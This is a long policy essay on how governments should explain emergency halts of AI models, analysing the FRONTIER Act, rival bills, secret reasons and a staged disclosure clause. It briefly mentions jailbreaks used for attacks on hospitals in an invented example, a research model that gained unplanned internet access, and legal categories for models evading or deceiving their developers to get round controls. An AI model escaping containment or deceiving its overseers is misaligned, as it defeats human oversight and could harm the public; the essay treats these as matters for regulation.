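Many secrets are dangerous only for a while. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team of such researchers, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix the flaw. The deadline matters because a maker that could delay publication indefinitely would have less reason to hurry.

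Governments sometimes publish orders late too. On 2 April 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive to federal agencies after Russian hackers broke into Microsoft's email system and stole messages between the company and the agencies. CISA told the agencies to work out what the hackers had taken and to change any exposed passwords. It published the directive nine days later, after a news site had reported on it.

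The delay gave agencies a head start, and hardly anyone outside government lost anything in the meantime. But the public notices an AI halt at once. A regulator could similarly delay publishing the technical details, but it would need to publish something on the first day.

Coordinated disclosure also works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. A software maker can often remove a flaw completely, after which the details are fairly safe to publish. An AI developer may block one version of a jailbreak but leave others open, and the method may work on other models, including open-weight ones that nobody can withdraw. Requiring the regulator to publish the details of a jailbreak on a fixed date could therefore be reckless. The law could instead require the regulator, on that date, either to publish them or to explain to an independent reviewer why they are still dangerous.

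Reviews of this kind need to happen while people still care about the decision. American classified records normally become public after 25 years, when a halted AI model would be obsolete. The Bingham Centre's *Submission to closed material procedures review*, written with the University of York, called for periodic reviews of secret judgments and a ban on destroying them.

A regulator could also make it harder to rewrite its secret reasons before releasing them. On the day of the halt, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even one word would produce a different code. When the regulator released its full reasons two years later, anyone could compare the codes to check that it had written them by the day of the halt, though not whether they were true.

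### Writing reasons for a secret audience

Officials may benefit from writing down their reasons even if the public never reads them. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that this practice keeps many of the benefits of public explanations. She thinks public reasons are almost always better, so she compares giving secret reasons with giving none.

Having to write out its reasons imposes some discipline on a body, whether or not the reasons are published. If the document then goes to several departments, people with different expertise will challenge its weak points. They may also know more than the public and be less tempted to play to an audience.

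Deeks also thinks that secret reasons can constrain officials later. Suppose a general explains in a secret memo why he released one prisoner of war. If he refuses to release a similar prisoner the next month, other departments that saw the memo will ask what has changed. They may not be able to overrule him, but they can delay, complain or trust him less, and some may leak the story.

In an AI halt, this would mean circulating all five parts of the statement to several departments before the order or soon after it. A technical agency might point out that a rival model had done just as badly in its tests, and officials might then halt both models or neither. Secret reasons could therefore make a regulator somewhat more consistent, even though outsiders could not tell.

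Deeks acknowledges that the constraint is weak. Readers inside the government may be junior to the person who wrote the reasons or share that person's assumptions. One of her examples is a series of secret Justice Department memos that approved harsh interrogation methods and that other officials relied on for several years. Another is the American decision to disband the Iraqi army after the 2003 invasion.

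Insiders can also share a misunderstanding of AI. If Judge Lin was right that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, consulting more officials with the same misunderstanding would not have helped much.

Secret reasons are even less useful against pretext. Deeks points out that officials may write down a credible reason that differs from the one they acted on. Challengers to the census citizenship question exposed the false reason by suing and obtaining internal documents. If that reason and the evidence against it had both been secret, they could not have challenged it. Deeks also warns that the public may take false comfort from hearing that officials debated a decision carefully in private.

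Written reasons that are kept secret probably do more to prevent careless halts than dishonest ones. A regulator that can't publish all its reasons should still record them, but people outside the agency need to be able to read the record, and some of them should understand AI better than the officials who wrote it.

### Turning a secret finding into a gist

In this invented example, a regulator halts a hosted model, Model R, for 30 days. The secret version of the regulator's reasons leaves the dangerous details in annexes. The gist omits anything that could identify the informant, help an attacker or expose a trade secret.

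| Secret finding | Public gist |
|---|---|
| "On 4 May an informant in a criminal group told us that its members had developed a jailbreak for Model R and were using the model to attack hospitals." | "We have evidence that criminals have used Model R to attack hospitals this spring." |
| "Our testers used the group's method (Annex A) and got past the safeguards in 34 of 40 attempts." | "Our testers got past the safeguards in 34 of 40 attempts." |
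| "In 22 of these, the model wrote working attack code for the product named in Annex B, which has an unfixed flaw." | "In 22 of these, the model wrote working attack code for software that hospitals use." |
| "The method exploits the design of the developer's filter (Annex C)." | "We have told the developer how the method works." |
| "The method worked on the two rival models named in Annex D in 3 and 5 of 40 attempts." | "The same method worked on two comparable models in 3 and 5 of 40 attempts." |
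| "We will lift the order if the method succeeds in no more than 1 of 40 attempts." | The same sentence |

The regulator can publish in full the legal power it used and the standard it applied. The gist would probably pass the test in AF, because the developer could search its records for attacks on hospitals that spring and dispute the regulator's claims. A statement such as "We have evidence of malicious use" would be too vague for the developer to answer.

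The gist still makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Readers could take "We have evidence" to mean records from twenty hospitals, when the regulator has one informant, who may be mistaken or lying. The regulator could instead write "We have one report, which we consider credible". If even that would put the informant at risk, the regulator could leave out any mention of the criminals and rely on its tests, provided that the tests alone justified the halt.

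The comparison with other models is also misleading. The criminals developed their method for Model R, so it would be expected to work better there. Another method might work just as well against the rivals. An expert would notice this at once from the secret version, but could not tell from the gist. The regulator could fix this without helping an attacker by adding, "This method was designed for Model R, so other models may be less safe than these results suggest."

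Publishing only the gist causes other problems that are harder to fix. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests. Small developers can't check their own models for the same weakness unless the regulator knows they exist and contacts them privately. Hospitals can't tell whether they use the vulnerable software, so the regulator would have to warn them separately and hope the warning didn't leak.

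An official who wanted to punish the developer could also have ordered the halt first, run the tests a week later and published the same gist. A security-cleared reviewer from outside the agency could compare the gist with the full file, check whether the tests came before the order, and publish a short note on whether the gist was fair.

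## How could a duty to give reasons for AI halts be written?

A law that requires officials to explain an AI halt must specify who reads the explanation, when it appears, and what happens if officials don't write one. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would let the government halt a model. The FRONTIER Act is the best one to start with because its section 8 addresses nearly all of these questions.

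Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier.

### When the Secretary could halt a model

Under the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or channels. It could also apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. The Secretary could stop a developer from training a model or using it internally, as well as from deploying it publicly.

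The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyber weapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one
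- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

"Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

Officials would have to connect their evidence to these numbers. In June they had a report of a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, had exposed minor and already known software flaws. Under section 8 they would also have needed to explain how somebody could use the jailbreak to kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The words "not otherwise publicly available" would have given them reason to compare Fable 5 with other tools, although it is unclear whether an answer from a competitor's paid model counts.

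The bill covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, section 8 won't cover those models. If Anthropic trained Fable 5 with fewer operations than the threshold, the government could not have used section 8 against it.

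Before issuing a full order, the Secretary would have to write down the factual basis for the finding and the principal reasons. If the Secretary has published testing methods that bear on the finding, officials would also have to apply them to the model and attach the results. This rule is sensible, but it requires no test results if the Secretary hasn't published any methods. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods by a set date. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks could be a starting point.

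Outside assessors could also start the process. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation to check their safety measures. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. A referral would at least give investigators a document dated before the order, making it harder for officials to invent the grounds afterwards.

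### What the developer, Congress and the public would receive

Under Section 8, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, then replace it with a final order after making the full finding.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The "preliminary basis" | The factual basis and principal reasons |
| Lifting conditions | Stated in the order | Stated in the order |
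| Copy to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |
| Publication | None required | Required, but with no deadline |
| Lapse | After 45 days at most | After 90 days, unless renewed |
| Court review | Generally not until there is a final order | Yes, including for arbitrariness |

Either kind of order must name the model, describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the risk, state the criteria for lifting the order, and describe any fix that would remove the danger. These requirements are good because a developer that received a proper provisional order would know roughly what officials were worried about and what to do next. Lutnick's June letter apparently met few of these requirements.

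But the public would not receive it. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, their renewals, and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. In an emergency, the provisional order takes the model offline, so users could wait six weeks for an official explanation. If the order then lapsed, they might never get one.

The publication rule is uneven in another way. When the Secretary lifts an order early, the decision and its basis become public, but when the Secretary refuses a developer's request to lift one, the refusal goes only to the developer. The public would therefore not see the cases in which officials decided that the danger remained.

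Four congressional committees would receive each order within three days, along with any test results, and officials would have to keep the submission unclassified as far as practicable. Section 8 does not stop the committees or the developer from publishing the order. In practice, the public would depend on someone choosing to release it, which was also the problem in June.

The order could bind people who had never seen it on an official website. Section 8 covers models that other people make by modifying the halted one, and models trained in substantial part on its answers after the order. It also binds anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison. A start-up that had adapted the model for its own customers would therefore have good reason to read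 the order.

The bill already lets the Secretary remove trade secrets, details of safeguards and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, as long as the published version describes and justifies each redaction. Congress could extend this rule to provisional orders by adding a few words and a deadline. Provisional orders rest on early evidence, some of which will turn out to be wrong, and a false public accusation from the government could do lasting damage to a developer. But keeping the order private would still expose the developer to harmful rumours, because customers notice immediately when a popular model disappears.

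### Hearings, time limits and courts

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order. This procedure treats urgency as a separate question, as American nuclear regulation does.

The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on. The clause makes no exception for classified evidence, so it goes further than the Ralls decision, and security agencies would probably ask Congress to change it.

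The Secretary bears the burden of proof in defending the order but also decides whether the defence succeeded, so the burden means much less. The bill lets the Secretary appoint the hearing officer, who can come from within the department.

Courts could not correct this quickly, because they could not suspend a provisional order before a final one replaced it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. That exception seems to cover challenges to the law, but not a claim that officials used a particular order to punish a company for its speech. A claim of that kind helped Anthropic get the Pentagon's designation blocked within a month, but under section 8 a developer with equally good evidence might have to wait longer.

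Review of final orders is much stronger than any review available in June. A court could apply the ordinary test of arbitrariness and the Chenery rule, which bars an agency from defending an order with reasons it did not give when it issued the order.

### The June halt on the FRONTIER clock

The table compares what happened with what the bill would have required if section 8 had been law and Lutnick had used it on 12 June.

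| Date | What happened | What section 8 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | A private letter to Anthropic | A provisional order, served on Anthropic |
| 15 June | Talks in Washington | Copies to four congressional committees by this date |
| 22 June | Models still offline | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| 26 June | A second private letter, restoring some access | A published decision lifting part of the order |
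| 30 June | The government withdrew the controls | A published decision lifting the rest |
| 27 July | Fable 5 already back for almost four weeks | The provisional order would have lapsed |

One provisional order would have covered the whole eighteen-day halt. The public would have received official reasons for ending the halt but not for starting it. No court could have reviewed the order in that time, except under the constitutional exception. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing on Monday 15 June, but the Secretary would have had until 15 July to decide.

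Anthropic would still have been better off, because on the first evening it would have had a written account of the danger and a list of conditions for lifting the halt, instead of a 90-minute demand by telephone followed by a bare letter. The committees would have had a copy three days before four House members sent Lutnick their twelve questions. Users would have gained very little until 26 June.

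The government could have extended the halt by replacing the provisional order with a final one by 27 July. If it had done so on that date, the halt could have lasted until 25 October, 135 days in all, before officials had to make a new finding.

Lutnick probably would not have needed section 8, though. The bill bars officials from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick gave a different ground in his letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. An official who wrote the same letter after the bill passed could argue that it did not concern catastrophic risk and that the export rules still applied, along with their exemption from most court review.

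Anthropic could have replied that the stated ground was a pretext. The bill lets a developer sue over an order that evades section 8, and David Sacks's remark about a "cyber weapon" would have been useful evidence of officials' real motive. But a law that depends on proving a hidden motive is hard to enforce. It would be simpler to require reasons for any federal order that takes a model away from its users, whatever danger or statute officials cite.

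### The revised bill and its rivals

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not published the full text ten days later. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version.

The main reported change in the revised bill is that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks. It would probably have blocked a state law requiring developers to publish any halt order they received, since such an order describes that kind of risk. Under the revised bill, California could try to get the reasons from the developer even if the federal government kept them private, though the developer might object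 that it could not publish secrets in a federal order.

Two newer bills would give the government more power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with FRONTIER and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Targeted News Service reports that Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released its draft text on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

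SAFE's timetable is its most important feature for a duty to give reasons. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for "a serious and immediate danger". But during those 18 months, officials might have to halt models before the government had finished writing the standards for them. They would then have to set a standard in the order itself, so the early orders would need the fullest explanations.

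Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. Licensing creates a different problem from an emergency order, because the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. The regulator could halt it for months without issuing any order, by not answering the application.

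An automatic time limit doesn't help there, since it would end a halt order but wouldn't grant a missing approval. The law would need a deadline for the decision and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. Treating silence as approval would be dangerous if nobody had finished testing the model. A safer rule would require the regulator to publish, by the deadline, either its decision or a short account of which tests remain and when it expects to finish them.

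Other proposals would give the same kind of power to different people. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its own models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a power to block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws.

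If Congress wrote a duty to give reasons into the Commerce Department's powers but not Homeland Security's, officials could order a halt through Homeland Security and explain less. This is another reason to apply the duty to every AI halt, whichever agency orders it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November for legislation that would let the government block risky training as well as releases. Section 8 of FRONTIER could also stop training. Nobody outside the company would notice such a halt, so no customers or journalists would ask about it. Users would have lost nothing yet, which weakens the case for telling them. But the risk of favouritism is greater, because a government could quietly hold back one developer for three months while its competitors kept working. A short public notice naming the developer and the legal power used would make this much harder to hide.

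### Should a company have to explain its own halt?

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in the second half of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

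OpenAI explained the second pause and what followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI therefore told the public what had gone wrong and what it had changed, which is more than the US government disclosed about Fable 5.

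Neither pause took a product away from anybody, whereas most arguments for public reasons concern people who lose something by force of law. Rivals and regulators would still benefit from knowing what happened, since the same accident could happen to them.

The main objection to a legal duty is that it would discourage companies from stopping. If a safety team noticed something odd and wanted to pause a training run for two days, a duty to explain every pause publicly would force it to involve lawyers and investor relations first, and somebody senior might prefer to watch the model for another day. A developer could also avoid the duty by calling the pause maintenance. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, but the incentive is clear, and the most valuable halts are the early ones, made on weak evidence that a company would be embarrassed to describe.

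American car recalls suggest a way round the problem, because the duty to report begins when a carmaker finds a defect, not when it stops selling the car. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for AI. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department, a category that includes:

- somebody gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights or stealing them
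- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a planned test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This duty applies whether the developer pauses or continues. A company that pauses does no extra paperwork and may look better in its report. OpenAI's September incident might have counted as a loss of control, depending on how seriously officials took the model's internet access.

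Such a duty can fail if a company puts off deciding that anything is wrong, as General Motors did with its ignition switches. The outside assessors would reduce this risk for the largest developers, because they could inspect records at any time. Smaller developers could more easily put off the decision. The incident reports also go to the government, not the public, although a regulator could publish summaries.

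Companies should probably have a slightly heavier duty when they withdraw a model from use because it has turned out to be dangerous. Customers may need to check code the model wrote or change passwords it handled. A short notice within a few days would be enough. There is much less reason to require one when a company delays a model it hasn't released, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or retires an old one that nobody considers unsafe.

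A company's notice should also disclose whether a government official asked for the halt. Otherwise, the public could mistake a government request for the company's own decision. OpenAI disclosed this when it limited the release of GPT-5.6, but another developer might withhold it to protect its relationship with the officials.

### A duty in stages

The strongest objections to public reasons concern timing and detail, so the duty could require brief reasons at first and fuller ones later. A clause for federal orders, with invented wording and deadlines, might read as follows:

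1. This section applies to any federal order that stops or restricts the public's use of an AI system, whatever law the official relies on.
2. The order takes effect when the official serves it on the developer and posts a public notice. The notice names the system and the legal power, describes the danger and the strength of the evidence in plain words, and gives the date on which the order will end.
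3. Within 72 hours the official publishes a full statement of reasons, with a gist of any secret grounds. The developer may add a reply of up to 500 words.
4. Within 21 days the official publishes the dated test results and other evidence, and describes each redaction. This duty continues even if the order has ended.
5. If the official misses a deadline in paragraph 3 or 4, the order lapses. A judge may extend each deadline once, by up to 72 hours.
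6. The official may not replace a lapsed order with a similar one unless the facts have materially changed.

The first notice should take less than an hour to write. On 12 June it could have read: "We have ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. We have a report that users can get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. We are still checking how serious this is. We will publish our full reasons by Monday evening." Customers would have learned that the concern was Fable 5's possible use in cyberattacks rather than, say, the theft of their data, and the notice would have revealed nothing about how to get past the safeguards.

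The full statement would have been due at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June. By then Anthropic's technical staff had reached Washington, so officials could have asked them about anything unclear. The officials would have had to explain how the jailbreak related to foreign military intelligence, and either give a reason for including Mythos 5 or drop it from the order. Anthropic could have printed its claim about other models directly below the statement.

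If nobody in the department could have written such a statement, the halt would have lasted three days instead of eighteen. But officials might well have written an adequate one, and the models would then have stayed offline while the two sides negotiated. The staged clause gives security experts and rival developers a statement to check in the first week, but it does not shorten a halt when the government has a decent case.

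The third stage would have been due on 3 July, three days after the government withdrew the order. Paragraph 4 keeps the duty in force after a halt is lifted, because otherwise officials could avoid publishing their evidence by lifting the halt on the twentieth day. The record would have included the date of the evaluation that Jeffrey Kessler later mentioned to Congress, if it existed.

**Is automatic lapse too dangerous?** A missed deadline is usually the government's fault, but ending a halt because of one could harm people outside the government. Suppose a model is halted because criminals were using it to attack hospitals, and an official then forgets to upload a required file. If the halt lapsed, the criminals could use the model to attack hospitals again.

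The judge's extension deals with most cases of this kind, and a developer that has seen convincing evidence about hospitals will probably keep the model offline even if the law allows it to be restored. A legislature that is still worried about such cases could choose a weaker penalty. The order could stay in force while the department compensates the developer for each day the statement is late, or while a judge decides within two days whether to end it. Compensation would be less risky for the public, but a department with a large budget might just pay rather than issue the statement on time.

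The lapse should also depend on whether a statement exists and covers all five parts, not on whether it is persuasive. If a developer could treat a weak argument as a missing one, it would claim that every order had lapsed on the third day. Whether the evidence is good enough should be decided at the hearing or in court.

Early statements will sometimes be wrong. An official might halt a model over one jailbreak and discover on the fourth day that the real danger is a different one. If the law held officials to their first account, they would make it as vague as possible. The law should let them add grounds later, provided that they mark these as new and say when they found them. A judge could then see which reasons led the official to order the halt.

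Congress could combine FRONTIER's timetable with the staged clause by keeping the 45-day and 90-day limits, the hearing and the burden of proof, and adding the public notice and the two later publications. A halt would then end after 72 hours unless officials had explained it, in which case the 45-day limit would apply.

### Boilerplate, renewals and quiet requests

Officials could meet every deadline and still tell people nothing. FRONTIER's requirement of "reasonable particularity" is meant to prevent this, but a developer could not enforce it in court until there was a final order. A standard form would help more, because officials could not fill in a box for a number with a general statement such as "public safety requires a suspension." The form could require them to state how many times testers tried the jailbreak and how often they succeeded, the dates of the tests, and how comparable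 models did in the same test.

A form can also mislead if it favors numerical answers, because officials will be tempted to run whatever test produces an impressive number. An intelligence warning might come with no test results, so the form should let officials say so and explain why they acted anyway. A security-cleared reviewer from outside the department could check the answers against the secret file.

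A developer should be able to challenge a vague statement of reasons without challenging the whole order. It could ask a judge to decide, within a few days, only whether the statement has enough detail for the developer to answer it. A judge does not need to understand how a model works to see that a statement includes no event, test or date.

The Secretary could also use renewals to avoid the duty. FRONTIER bars a second provisional order on the same facts, a rule close to the one the Supreme Court applied to the SEC's repeated trading suspensions. But it would let the Secretary renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each. The provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model offline for 405 days. By then the model would probably be obsolete and the developer would have given up.

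The bill requires a new finding each time, "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal", and the Secretary must publish it. This is a better safeguard than shareholders had against the SEC. But there are few new facts about a model that has been offline for three months. Nobody has used it, so there are no new incidents, and the old test results are unchanged. An official could honestly repeat them in the next finding.

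The law could require officials to repeat the tests before each renewal, on the developer's latest version and on the best models available to the public. If other models had caught up, the halt would no longer prevent much, and officials would have to explain why it should continue. Congress could also make the department get a court's permission to extend the halt after the second renewal, instead of leaving the developer to sue.

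Informal requests are the hardest to control. The GPT-5.6 restriction needed no order because OpenAI agreed to it. FRONTIER's section 8 covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so it might apply to a request. But its remedy is to make the action unenforceable and let the developer sue. A request is already unenforceable, and a developer that agreed to one to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to go to court over it. The clause gives customers no right to sue.

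The law could require an official who asks a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model to log the request and the reason, and require the department to publish the entry within 30 days, with redactions. Only telling a developer about a flaw would not have to be logged. The log would have included both the 90-minute demand of 12 June and the request to OpenAI two weeks later. Banning requests would be a mistake, because an official who learns of a flaw at midnight should be able to phone the developer and suggest switching something off, which may be all that is needed.

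The Center for American Progress is worried about political favouritism and has called for mandatory disclosures. A log of restrictions would expose only part of that favouritism. The department would also have to publish who kept access during each restriction, because a list of approved partners can reveal a political favour that a well-written statement about cyberattacks would not.

Some officials will halt a deployment by telephone and write nothing down. Requiring the developer to keep its own record would make this riskier for them, since either side could later expose the other. The requirement would not help if both sides preferred silence. A company that wanted its next model approved and an official who wanted no questions from Congress could still agree privately to delay a launch until the autumn.
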